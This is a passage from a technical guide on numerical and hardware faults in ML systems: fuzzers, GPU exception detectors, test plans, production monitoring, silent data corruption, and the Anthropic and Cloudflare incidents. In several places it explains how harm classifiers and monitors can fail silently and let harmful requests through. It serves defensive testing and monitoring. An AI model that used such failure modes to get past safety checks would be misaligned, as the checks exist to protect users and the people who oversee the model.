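Clipping values inside a model can cause saturation, just as clipping rewards does.

### Soft Assertions

GRIST and RANUM depend on handwritten failure conditions. Such a condition is easy to write for the exponential in float32, where every input must stay below about 88.72, but much harder for most other operations. In *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*, Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues list 61 unstable functions in PyTorch and TensorFlow. They tried to write down the inputs that make each one fail, and succeeded for 11.

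Their alternative is to train a small classifier, called a soft assertion, for each function. It predicts whether the current values will make the function fail and, if not, which way to change them. The method works as follows:

1. Test the function by itself. Start from about 100 inputs and increase or decrease each one until the result changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right.
2. Turn the results into labelled examples. If 10 fails and 30 works, the examples are "30: decrease" and "10: no change".
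3. Train a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, on these examples.
4. Run the whole application on a random input and pause just before the unstable function. If the soft assertion returns "increase" or "decrease", use gradients to work out how to change the application's input.
5. If it returns "no change", let the function finish and check whether the output is actually wrong.

The fuzzer also remembers earlier attempts. If the label was "increase" at 10 and "decrease" at 100, the next input lies between them.

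The last step needs a way to recognise a wrong output. The team designed six checks, which are also useful without the fuzzer:

| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| Is the output NaN or infinite? | Division by a number close to zero |
| Is it outside the possible range? | A cosine greater than 1 |
| Does a rearranged formula agree? | x − (m + log y) compared with x − m − log y |
| Does a more stable algorithm agree? | Two methods of inverting a matrix |
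| Does another library agree? | A cosine similarity of 0.753 in NumPy and 0.138 in PyTorch |
| Does a wider format agree? | The remainder of 1,933,053,808 divided by 53 is 35 in float32 and 19 in float64 |

The remainder in the last row is 16 too high because float32 can't represent the first number, 1,933,053,808, exactly and rounds it up by 16.

A guard against division by zero can also cause an error in cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. PyTorch treats any vector shorter than 10^−8 as if its length were 10^−8. In one of the paper's examples, this lowered a similarity from 0.91 to 0.84 and raised the program's final answer from 0.09 to 0.16, though both answers look normal.

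The soft assertions were not very accurate. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.61 and 0.67 depending on input size. The fuzzer still worked because it checks each suspected failure, so a wrong hint mostly wastes time. Training the soft assertions took less than two minutes per function on average.

Sharmin and colleagues compared their fuzzer with five others on the GRIST benchmark, which has 79 programs with known numerical bugs, and on 15 real programs from GitHub. Each tool had 30 minutes per program.

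| Tool | Known bugs found in the GRIST benchmark (of 79) | Bugs found in the 15 real programs |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Assertion Fuzzer | 79 | 13 |
| RANUM | 79 | 3 |
| GRIST | 78 | 3 |
| Atheris | 25 | 3 |
| PyFuzz | 24 | 3 |
| Hypothesis | 23 | 3 |

The three specialised tools now differ on the benchmark only in speed. The new fuzzer took 0.65 seconds per bug on average, compared with 2.2 for RANUM and 44 for GRIST. The tools differ much more on the real programs, but there are only 15 of these, and the team found them by searching for functions that its fuzzer supports, such as `exp` and softmax. The developers of the affected programs had confirmed one of the 13 new bugs.

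Nine of the 13 produced NaN or infinity. The other four were a wrong answer from an equation solver, a disagreement over cosine similarity, an invalid-input error, and wrong predictions from a brain-scan classifier.

### The tumour classifier

The brain-scan classifier, TumorScope, is a small network that estimates the probability that an MRI image shows a tumour. It labelled several images "no tumor" although a tumour was visible in them. For four of them its outputs were between 0.4984 and 0.4991, just too low for a "tumor" label. After a repair, the outputs for the same images were between 0.75 and 0.97.

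Sharmin and colleagues traced the fault to the method that sets a layer's random starting weights. With badly scaled weights, many of the layer's outputs were negative. The next operation replaced these with zeros, which the following layer passed on, so the final layer received almost no information about the image. The output of 0.499 corresponds to a d of about −0.004, and the sigmoid gives 0.5 for an input of zero.

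No value was NaN, infinite or out of range, so every test for non-finite scores would have passed. The case is good evidence that badly scaled numbers can invert a label without any visible error, but it is weak evidence about rounding. The repair changed the starting weights, which required retraining, so the comparison is between two separately trained networks. Running the original network in a wider format would probably have changed little. Atheris, PyFuzz and Hypothesis also triggered this fault in the paper's tests, so finding it did not require a soft assertion.

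The same thing could happen in a harm classifier. If its last layer received almost no information, it might score nearly every request at 0.499, and a rule that blocks at 0.5 would allow them all. But most guard models start from a trained language model whose weights have a sensible scale, and only a new output layer or a probe starts from random weights. Testing the classifier on a few dozen labelled harmful examples would also make a failure this complete obvious.

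A partial failure is more worrying because average accuracy can stay high. For example, a classifier might stop distinguishing harmful from harmless inputs only in long documents or in one language. A tester can look for this by plotting the scores separately for each type of input. If almost all the scores for one type lie within 0.01 of each other, across both harmful and harmless examples, the classifier is probably not using the content.

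### Comparing two implementations

When there is no NaN to look for, a second implementation can provide the expected answer. Rathnasuriya and colleagues describe a case in which the GPU library CuPy combined an array containing 257 with an array of 8-bit integers and returned 1, because 8-bit integers roll over after 255. SciPy, running on a CPU, returned 257. In another case, the data library cuDF converted −72,462.12 to an integer and got 13,437. The same error in a safety score would move it from far below any threshold to far above it.

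The team also built GPU-NBDetect, which runs mathematical functions on both kinds of processor. It generates inputs by flipping individual bits and changing exponents, concentrating on boundaries such as 0.5. It reported 226 bugs in 186 functions, and developers confirmed 60 of them.

The number of bugs reported depends on the tolerance. GPU-NBDetect reports a rounding bug if two results differ by more than 0.0000001, which is less than the gap between 1 and the next float32 number. A difference in the last bit can therefore count as a bug. Developers who examined the rounding errors said the results were within the supported error range. For a safety classifier, it makes more sense to base the tolerance on d, so that a difference counts only if it could change a decision.

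Comparison can also expose faults in a compiler. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) presents FUEL, a fuzzer that uses language models to generate test programs, runs each one on two backends (the parts of a library that carry out the calculation) and compares the results. The paper reports 104 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, of which developers confirmed 93 and fixed 53. One of the fixed bugs, CVE-2025-46148, was an incorrect optimisation in PyTorch that changed the result of subtracting two parts of a tensor (an array of numbers).

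Fuzzers of this kind still miss most bugs. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (2023) tested three fuzzers on known bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow. Together, they missed 235 of the 257 bugs within their scope, or 91%. A clean result from a fuzzer is therefore weak evidence that a library is free of bugs.

*Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied tools that alter existing models and compare the results in different libraries. These tools reported many duplicate crashes and NaNs, but few cases where the libraries gave different finite results. Developers ignored most of the reports, often because the altered models were unlike anything people use. A team testing its own classifier can avoid this problem by testing the actual model with realistic inputs.

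Some fuzzers discard numerical differences. *Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries* (2023) describes a filter that removes false positives caused by numerical instability. This makes sense when looking for coding mistakes in gradient calculations, but a safety tester may want the cases the filter removes.

### Perturbing the rounding

If a result depends on rounding, changing the rounding at random should change the result. *Fuzzy PyTorch* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of PyTorch that does this. One of its modes, stochastic rounding, picks one of the two nearest floating-point numbers at random, with the nearer one more likely. An exact result 30% of the way from the lower number to the higher rounds up 30% of the time. The tester can trust the digits that stay the same across ten or more runs.

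The team tried this on a model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech. The model's probabilities agreed to only about four digits across the runs. Choosing the label with the highest probability hid this variation, so accuracy agreed to about six digits, which suggested that rounding hardly mattered.

For a safety classifier with a threshold of 0.8, agreement to four digits would mean scores differ by roughly 0.0001, which would rarely change a decision. The tester should therefore record d in every run.

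Fuzzy PyTorch ran 5 to 60 times faster than Verrou, an older tool that can slow a deep-learning model by a factor of 10 to 1,000. But it works only on CPUs, and the largest model tested had 341 million parameters. It also doesn't perturb PyTorch's exponential and logarithm functions, because random rounding inside them caused large errors, and it doesn't perturb argmax either. The last steps of a safety classifier usually depend on these functions, so those steps need a separate test.

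Zhang, Papadakis and Zhou (2025), in *FuMi*, slightly change a layer's input while the model is running and measure the change in its output. They tested 21 PyTorch operations in nine models and found that convolution and linear layers often failed to meet their precision requirements. For attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in a text, the largest relative error was at least 1%. This was 13 times the error found by a tool that tests operations in isolation, which is a good reason to test layers inside the model as well.

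A maximum relative error of 1% doesn't mean that a harm score moves by 1%. An output that changes from 0.0001 to 0.000101 has a relative error of 1%, but the change may have almost no effect on the final score.

### Exception detectors for graphics processors

A fuzzer may show that an input produces NaN without showing where the NaN began. Exception detectors check the result of each instruction and report the first bad value. They also find NaNs that disappear before the output, for example after a comparison has made the program take the wrong branch. *FlowFPX* (2024) warns that such a NaN can make a result invalid without the user noticing.

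*Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX* (Li, Laguna and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that adds the checks for exceptional values that NVIDIA's graphics processors lack. It works on compiled programs, including NVIDIA's closed libraries. The tool found exceptional values in 26 of 151 programs when they ran on the test data supplied with them. Twelve of the 26 produced NaN, infinity or a division by zero, and the other 14 produced only subnormal numbers.

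GPU-FPX's detector slowed more than 60% of the programs by less than a factor of ten. One machine-learning program took 70 minutes with full checking, but only 5 minutes when the detector checked one in every 256 calls to each routine, and it still found the same exceptions. Sampling can miss exceptions in other programs. When the detector checked one call in 64, it found fewer serious exceptions in 3 of the 12 programs that had them.

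GPU-FPX handles float32 and float64 but not the 16-bit formats common in guard models. Testing the model in float32 instead may remove the overflow that the test is meant to find. Until a detector supports the format in use, developers have to add their own checks for non-finite values between layers.

AMD's graphics processors have exception registers and traps, but trapping is off by default. The tool FloatGuard (Miao, Laguna and Rubio-González, 2025) turns trapping on, and it found exceptions in 9 of 56 benchmark programs. Fast-arithmetic compiler settings reduced the total number of exceptions by 37.3%, although some programs produced new ones. Li and colleagues also saw new exceptions on NVIDIA hardware, where one program gained six divisions by zero after the compiler settings turned subnormal numbers into zero. The detector therefore has to run on a program compiled with the same settings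 as the deployed one.

On some chips, a search for NaN and infinity can miss an overflow. According to Huawei's *Floating-Point Exception Detection*, the company's Atlas training products replace an overflowed result with the largest value the format can hold. A test on such hardware should also count values exactly at that maximum.

### The 32 bugs from Namur

Berg, Krodinger and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Fault Detection for C-Extended Python Projects with Automated Unit Test Generation*, tested 1,648 modules from 21 Python libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and NumPy. These libraries contain C or C++ code, where a fault can crash the whole Python process, including the test generator. The researchers therefore ran each test in a separate process. They found 213 distinct causes of failure and 32 previously unknown bugs.

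None of the 213 bugs was classified as a numerical failure. There were 185 invalid memory accesses, 25 aborts and 3 timeouts, and a large share came from missing checks on function arguments. The tool can also record the operating system's signal for arithmetic errors, but no such signal appears in the results. Its absence is little evidence about floating-point faults, which normally raise no signal. The study looked for crashes, so it could not have found a wrong score.

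The paper reports that developers had confirmed most of the 32 bugs but fixed only a few, and had decided not to fix some of the others. The heading of the University of Namur's announcement described all 32 as already fixed. For a team testing a safety classifier, the most useful part of the work is that it runs each test in a separate process, so the remaining tests can continue after a crash.

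### A test plan before deployment

The cheapest place to start is the code that turns logits into a decision. The tester replaces the model with a short function that returns chosen logits, so each test takes almost no time. A float16 number has only 65,536 possible bit patterns, and two float16 logits have about 4.3 billion combinations. At 100 million combinations a second, a program can test all of them in 43 seconds. This is impossible for float32, so the tester has to choose values at the boundaries of each operation:

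| Operation | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Exponential | Just below and above the overflow limit, about 11.09 in float16 and 88.72 in float32 |
| Logarithm | 0, the smallest subnormal number, and the numbers on either side of 1 |
| Division | Denominators of zero, the small added constant, and minus that constant |
| Sum or average | No items, one item, and one very large item among many small ones |
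| Format conversion | The largest value of the new format and a value just above it |
| Threshold | The threshold itself and the nearest number on each side |
| Reward normalisation | Equal rewards, and equal rewards except for one that differs by a single rounding step |

The next tests should run the real model on an empty text, a single token, the longest permitted text and a text that is one token too long. The longest and shortest texts should also go in the same batch, since padding and batch size can change the calculation. For long documents, the tester should place the same harmful passage at the beginning, middle and end in turn, and check that the decision stays the same.

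To test extreme magnitudes, the program records the largest value in each layer and compares it with the format's limit. If the largest float16 activation is 30,000, multiplying it by 2.2 will cause an overflow. The tester can then multiply one layer's activations by 2, 4, 8 and so on, and confirm that the system reports a failed check when the first non-finite value appears.

The third set of tests injects bad values at every interface: the model's output, each separate score, the combined score, the message to the next program and any stored record. At each one, the tester substitutes NaN, plus infinity, minus infinity, the format's largest value and a missing value, one at a time. Five interfaces and five values make 25 tests, or 50 if each is run once with a harmful request and once with a harmless one. With several classifiers, the tester has to try the bad value in each position, because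 the result of Python's `max` can depend on the order of its arguments when one of them is NaN.

Each test needs an expected decision:

| System | The test passes if |
|---|---|
| Safety classifier | The harmful request never gets "allow", and the log records any failed check |
| Monitor | An alarm or a "check failed" message reaches whoever has to act on it |
| Reward model | An invalid reward never changes the weights, and the better answer in each valid pair still gets the higher normalised reward |

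These criteria assume a system that fails closed. A team that has chosen to let a low-risk filter fail open should expect "allow" and a record of the failed check. In both cases, the absence of a crash doesn't show that the test passed. A crash can pass the safety test if the surrounding system blocks the request, but it still counts as a reliability fault. The tests also need a separate limit on how many harmless requests are blocked, because otherwise a classifier that blocks everything would pass.

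The tester also has to check that the tests can fail. Replacing rule C with rule A, or removing the subtraction of the largest logit, should make at least one test fail. If it doesn't, the tests are not reaching that part of the code.

The team can use any remaining time for fuzzing. The fuzzer can search for NaN and also for the largest difference between the deployed model's d and a reference value computed in a wider format, starting with requests near the threshold. If a million independent random inputs produce no wrong "allow", the true rate for inputs of that kind is probably below three in a million. This estimate does not apply to inputs from someone who searches for failures deliberately. The team should add every failing input to its regular tests but restrict access to the collection, because anyone who has one of these inputs can use it to get past the check until the fault is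 repaired.

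## Monitoring scores in production and responding to failures

Tests before release can't catch failures caused by a later driver update or a processor that starts to fail after a year in service, so the operator has to monitor the scores while the system runs. Most of the useful measurements are simple counts.

| What to record | When to alert |
|---|---|
| Requests sent to the check, and scores returned | The two counts differ |
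| NaN, plus infinity and minus infinity, counted separately at the logits and at the final score | The rate rises above its usual level, which is often zero |
| Scores of exactly 0, exactly 1, and any default value or clipping limit | The share changes sharply |
| The distribution of d, the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit | The median, or the share above the threshold, leaves its usual range |
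| d for known test inputs | It moves further than it did in the acceptance test |

The program should keep these figures separately for each server, model version and number format, because a fault often affects only one server, version or format. An hour with no alarms from a monitor can be as suspicious as an hour with unusually many.

The normal share of scores of exactly 0 and 1 depends on the floating-point format. In float32, a confident classifier may often score exactly 1, but the sigmoid gives exactly 0 only when d is below about −88. Even a few zeros therefore suggest another source, such as a default value or a replaced NaN.

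### A fault that the average hides

Suppose a harm classifier runs on 20 servers and scores 100,000 requests an hour. After an update, the model on one server produces NaN for every request, and a later line of code replaces each NaN with 0.

| Hourly figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.0500 | 0.0475 |
| Requests blocked | 1,000 | 950 |
| Non-finite final scores | 0 | 0 |
| Non-finite logits | 0 | 5,000 |
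| Scores of exactly 0 | 2 | 5,002 |

If the average score normally varies between 0.045 and 0.055 over a day, an average of 0.0475 will not trigger an alert. The fall in blocked requests will not trigger one either, because chance alone often changes that number by 30 or more. But the number of zero scores has risen 2,500-fold, and all the new ones come from one server. Meanwhile, the classifier is letting through about 50 requests an hour that it should have blocked.

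Training runs can hide faults in the same way. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a 2026 paper, traced one failure to 32 consecutive weights, out of 2 trillion, that had jumped by more than 10 million. The paper doesn't give the effect on the average weight, but even if all 32 had jumped by 10 million in the same direction, the average would have moved by only 0.00016. Tracking the largest weight in each layer would have revealed the fault immediately.

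### Test inputs with known scores

A shift in the distribution of scores can come from a fault in the system or from a change in traffic. A news event, for example, can double the number of requests about weapons overnight. Known test inputs help to tell these apart, because their scores should stay the same whatever users are asking about. If only the live scores shift, the traffic has probably changed, but if the test scores shift too, the fault is in the system.

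The test inputs have to take the same route as real requests, in the same batches and without a cache, or they won't test the process that scores real requests. The inputs chosen for the acceptance test can be reused here. The program should leave the test inputs' scores out of the traffic statistics.

Sending 20 test inputs to each of 20 servers every ten minutes takes 57,600 classifications a day. For a service with 10 million daily requests, that adds 0.6% to the computing load. Each server receives 2,880 test inputs a day, so a fault that spoils one request in 1,000 has about a 94% chance of affecting at least one of them that day. A fault that spoils one in a million would usually go undetected for months.

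### Anthropic's compiler fault

In August and September 2025, three faults reduced the quality of answers from Anthropic's Claude models. One arose from a precision mismatch in the serving code and a latent bug in XLA, the compiler for Google's TPU chips. It affected approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most probable next tokens quickly but not always exactly.

Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), says a bug affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, a span of 11 days, and later adds Opus 3. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a summary of the company's postmortem, says the compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic attributed all the problems to infrastructure bugs, not to an attack or heavy demand.

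The three faults overlapped, and each caused different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so users' reports didn't point to a single cause. Roune, who led software development for Google's TPUv3 chip, argues in *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers* that approximate top-k was new and had received too little testing. He considers intermittent wrong results the worst kind of software bug because they can pass testing and then go unnoticed for a long time.

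A general quality evaluation is a poor way to find such a bug. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of 500 questions right, and a fault corrupts 1% of its answers. The expected score falls to 79.2%, but chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.8 percentage points.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating user feedback without sacrificing privacy. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, objected that the company was relying on more evaluations when it lacked unit tests. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its outputs, so a person had to notice that they were wrong. Hearn's objection seems right for this kind of fault, because a unit test can compare the fast operation's output with the result of exactly sorting the same numbers, and fail on a single wrong answer.

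Finding rare faults still takes many test cases. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* presents a method whose compute use grows with the logarithm of a bug's rarity. Finding a one-in-a-million bug therefore takes about twice as much compute as finding a one-in-a-thousand bug, instead of 1,000 times as much.

The incident affected chat models, but a guard model that writes "safe" or "unsafe" picks its word the same way. A fault in that step could make it write the less probable word. Reading the two logits directly avoids this particular risk.

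### Cloudflare's bot scores

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, gives each request a score that its customers can use to block bots. On 18 November 2025, this scoring system caused the company's worst outage since 2019. The outage did not result from an attack or a rounding error.

Cloudflare (2025) traced it to a change in database permissions. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file listing the features that the scoring model uses. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The oversized file exceeded the limit, and the two versions of Cloudflare's proxy (the program that handles incoming requests) failed differently:

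| Proxy | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The program stopped on an unhandled error | Visitors saw error pages |
| Old version | Every request received a bot score of 0 | Customers' blocking rules treated people as bots |

The old version's failure more closely resembles that of a broken safety classifier. It returned no errors, so an error count would have looked normal while the share of zeros rose to 100%. The default score of zero happened to be on the "bot" side of the scale. If low scores had meant "human", the same fault would have classified every bot as human.

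Diagnosis was slow partly because the system kept recovering. Cloudflare generated the file every five minutes, and at first only some of the database servers produced the bad version. Engineers suspected an attack, and a coincidental outage of the company's separately hosted status page seemed to confirm it.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) says the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, but in the company's original account, significant failures began at 11:20 and core traffic had largely recovered by 14:30, three hours and ten minutes later. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

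Two weeks later, Cloudflare had a smaller problem with the same product. According to IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025), a copy of the company's status notice, an incorrect bot score of 1 was causing more traffic to be blocked. The notice gave no cause, so this can't be classed as a numerical fault either, but counting the scores at each end of the range is a natural way to catch this kind of problem.

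In a 2026 follow-up, Cloudflare said that configuration files now usually reach the network gradually, with automatic rollback if the system's health declines. If new data is unreadable, the software keeps the last working version, which the company calls "fail stale". If there is no such version, the software fails open or closed, depending on the product, and bot scoring fails open. Keeping the last working version suits a safety classifier too, but if there isn't one, the operator of a high-risk check would probably choose to fail closed.

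### Silent data corruption

Faulty hardware can also return a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. These faults are rare on any one chip but occur regularly across a large training fleet.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) cites Meta's figure of six interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, or about one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that silent corruption occurred every week or two during Gemini training. In the 32,000-GPU job with the 32 runaway weights, numerical problems or silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, but the published figure doesn't separate the two causes.

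ByteDance has the best recent measurement of how often corruption occurs, because it looked for corruption instead of waiting for a run to fail. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty processors in 35 million GPU-hours, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a training job on 10,000 processors would have an incident about every eight days. If serving carries the same risk as training, a safety classifier on 100 processors would have one about every two years. The faulty processor may then keep corrupting scores until someone removes it.

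Counting non-finite values will miss most of these faults. Only 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss.

Passing a test doesn't prove that a processor is healthy either. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty processor and saw only three different wrong results. One was close to zero, one was large with the wrong sign, and one was infinite. The maker's diagnostic test caught two of eight machines known to be faulty. All eight had passed screening before they entered service.

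Some hardware faults develop with age, so an operator has to repeat hardware tests throughout a machine's life. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 defective processors at ByteDance. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment.

Lei and colleagues' detector checks matrix multiplications by comparing sums. If C = AB, the sum of each row of C must equal the corresponding row of A multiplied by the row sums of B. For example, if A is the single row (2, 3) and B has rows (1, 4) and (5, 2), then C is (17, 14), which adds up to 31. The row sums of B are 5 and 7, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 is also 31. Rounding causes small mismatches, so the detector adds in float32 and replays suspicious calculations when the processor would otherwise be idle. It also compares results that training already computes twice. The whole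 system slowed training by 0.86%.

Meta has a similar check for its AMD processors. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how the check replays calculations, compares results across all the processors in a machine, and removes the machine from service if one processor's result differs from all the others. The check caught more than twice as much corruption as the manufacturer's tool.

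As a simpler check, the operator of a classifier can send a small sample of requests to a second machine and compare d. If both machines use the same deterministic configuration, any difference points to a fault. With 10 million requests a day on 100 processors, a 0.1% sample covers about 100 requests per processor each day. At that rate, it would take about a day to find a processor that corrupts 1% of its scores, but could take decades to find one that corrupts a millionth of them.

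### Memory errors and error-correcting memory

Memory can fail even when the arithmetic is correct, and an attacker can cause such errors deliberately. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor by running a separate program on the same processor. One flipped bit in a stored weight could lower an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. The size of the error depends on which bit flips. In float16, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into 32,768, while flipping the last fraction bit changes it by less than 0.0005.

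NVIDIA advised customers to enable error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a single flipped bit. On the card the researchers tested, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. That overhead seems reasonable for a safety classifier, particularly on a processor that several customers share.

ECC does not protect the arithmetic units, and Zheng and colleagues found no relation between ECC error counts and silent corruption. Lei and colleagues found a single-bit memory error that ECC had failed to report. An operator should therefore also periodically recompute the digest of the weights in the processor's memory, since checking the file on disk won't reveal a change to the loaded copy.

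### TrainCheck

Software bugs can corrupt training just as quietly, and the loss often looks normal long afterwards. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a University of Michigan tool that looks for broken rules instead of unusual losses.

TrainCheck records function calls and the model's state during healthy training runs. It then looks for rules that always hold and works out when each one applies. For example, copies of a weight on different processors must stay equal, but only if the processors are supposed to share that weight. During a new run, the tool checks the rules at every step and reports any that fail and where.

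In a test on 20 reproduced real training errors that had caused no crash, TrainCheck detected 18 within one training step. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. This is strong evidence that it can detect software faults of the kinds it can describe as rules, but 20 chosen cases can't establish a detection rate for all silent errors. A bug already present in the "healthy" runs may also become part of the rules.

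A team can write a few rules for a reward pipeline by hand. Within each group, the normalised rewards must add up to nearly zero and be in the same order as the raw rewards. The second rule would catch a sign reversed during normalisation, but not one reversed earlier, so the team still needs the known pairs of better and worse answers.

### Responding to a failure

The operator first contains the fault by taking the affected server or version out of service, switching to the last working one, and applying the chosen failure policy to anything that can't be scored. Before restarting a machine, the operator should save its logs, software versions and a few failing inputs with their logits, because a restart can hide a hardware fault without repairing it. One processor in Lei and colleagues' study passed every diagnostic test after a reboot, but the same memory fault returned a month later.

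The team next recomputes the affected decisions from the original inputs, in float32 or wider and on a healthy machine. It starts from the last test that gave the right answer rather than from the alert. If the faulty server in the earlier example ran for six hours, it handled 30,000 requests, of which the classifier should have blocked about 300. The team reviews wrongly allowed requests first, especially those an agent acted on. It then removes content, reverses actions where it can, and restores anything wrongly blocked. After its outage, Cloudflare similarly reviewed and corrected all the emails that its automatic sorting had failed to move.

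Recomputing scores requires the original inputs, which may be private. Keeping them for a week under restricted access would cover most faults found by daily tests, but not a fault that takes a month to notice. If the service has stored only d, it can apply a corrected threshold but can't repair a wrong score.

To find the cause, the team replays a failing input on the faulty and healthy systems and looks for the first value that differs. The first NaN may appear much later, because a number can be wrong but still finite for several layers before anything overflows. A few widely spaced checks are the best way to start. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, comparing results only where processors exchange data added 4.3% to the running time, while checking after every operation added 684%. Detailed checking also changed the timing enough to make some faults rarer and produce new NaNs.

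Lockwood, in *Silent data corruption*, recommends going back to a checkpoint and recomputing to see whether a strange result returns. But a single normal result doesn't rule out a hardware fault. In Lei and colleagues' study, a faulty processor gave a visibly different loss in only one of 50 identical runs. At that rate, it takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault again.

After the fix, the failing input becomes a regression test. The test has to fail on the old code, pass on the new code, and check the decision automatically. Varying the input also helps. Roune built a fuzzer that turned one compiler test into about 20 by making it more complicated in ways that should not change the result.

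Finally, the operator tells the people affected and the maintainers of any faulty library or hardware. A useful notice gives the dates, the share of decisions affected, the direction of the errors, the cause if known, and what has changed. Cloudflare published its account on the day of the outage, and Anthropic published its postmortem on 17 September, 12 days after the end date it gave for the Haiku bug. If the fault can still be exploited somewhere, the notice should leave out the inputs that trigger it.

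### When a faulty reward has already trained a model

Correcting the reward code does not correct a model already trained on the faulty reward, and further training with the right reward may not correct it either. If the model now shows the bad behaviour in every answer to a prompt, all of those answers may receive the same low reward. Their normalised rewards are then zero, so they provide no training signal.

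The team should stop the run and return to the last checkpoint from before the first bad reward. Suppose the trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the fault began at step 730, and the alert came at step 1,150. The team should return to the checkpoint from step 700, which discards 450 steps of training. The checkpoint from step 1,100 includes 370 steps of faulty training, even though it may look healthy.

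The team has to restore the optimiser's state to the same point, because it holds running averages of past gradients, including the faulty ones. The team can then rescore the saved answers to measure the damage, but should generate new answers for training, since the affected model generated the old ones.

It is harder to tell when a fault began if it is in the hardware. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault visible in only 0.01% of steps may spoil ten or more checkpoints before anyone notices. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes a lightweight check that flags harmful weight updates as they happen, which would narrow the search. If the team can't establish when the fault began, the safe choice is to restart from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

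If the model is already in service, the operator should go back to the previous version during retraining. The damage may also have spread to other models. Anyone who used the faulty model's answers to train a smaller model, a classifier or a new reward model has to trace those answers and decide whether to retrain the models trained on them.
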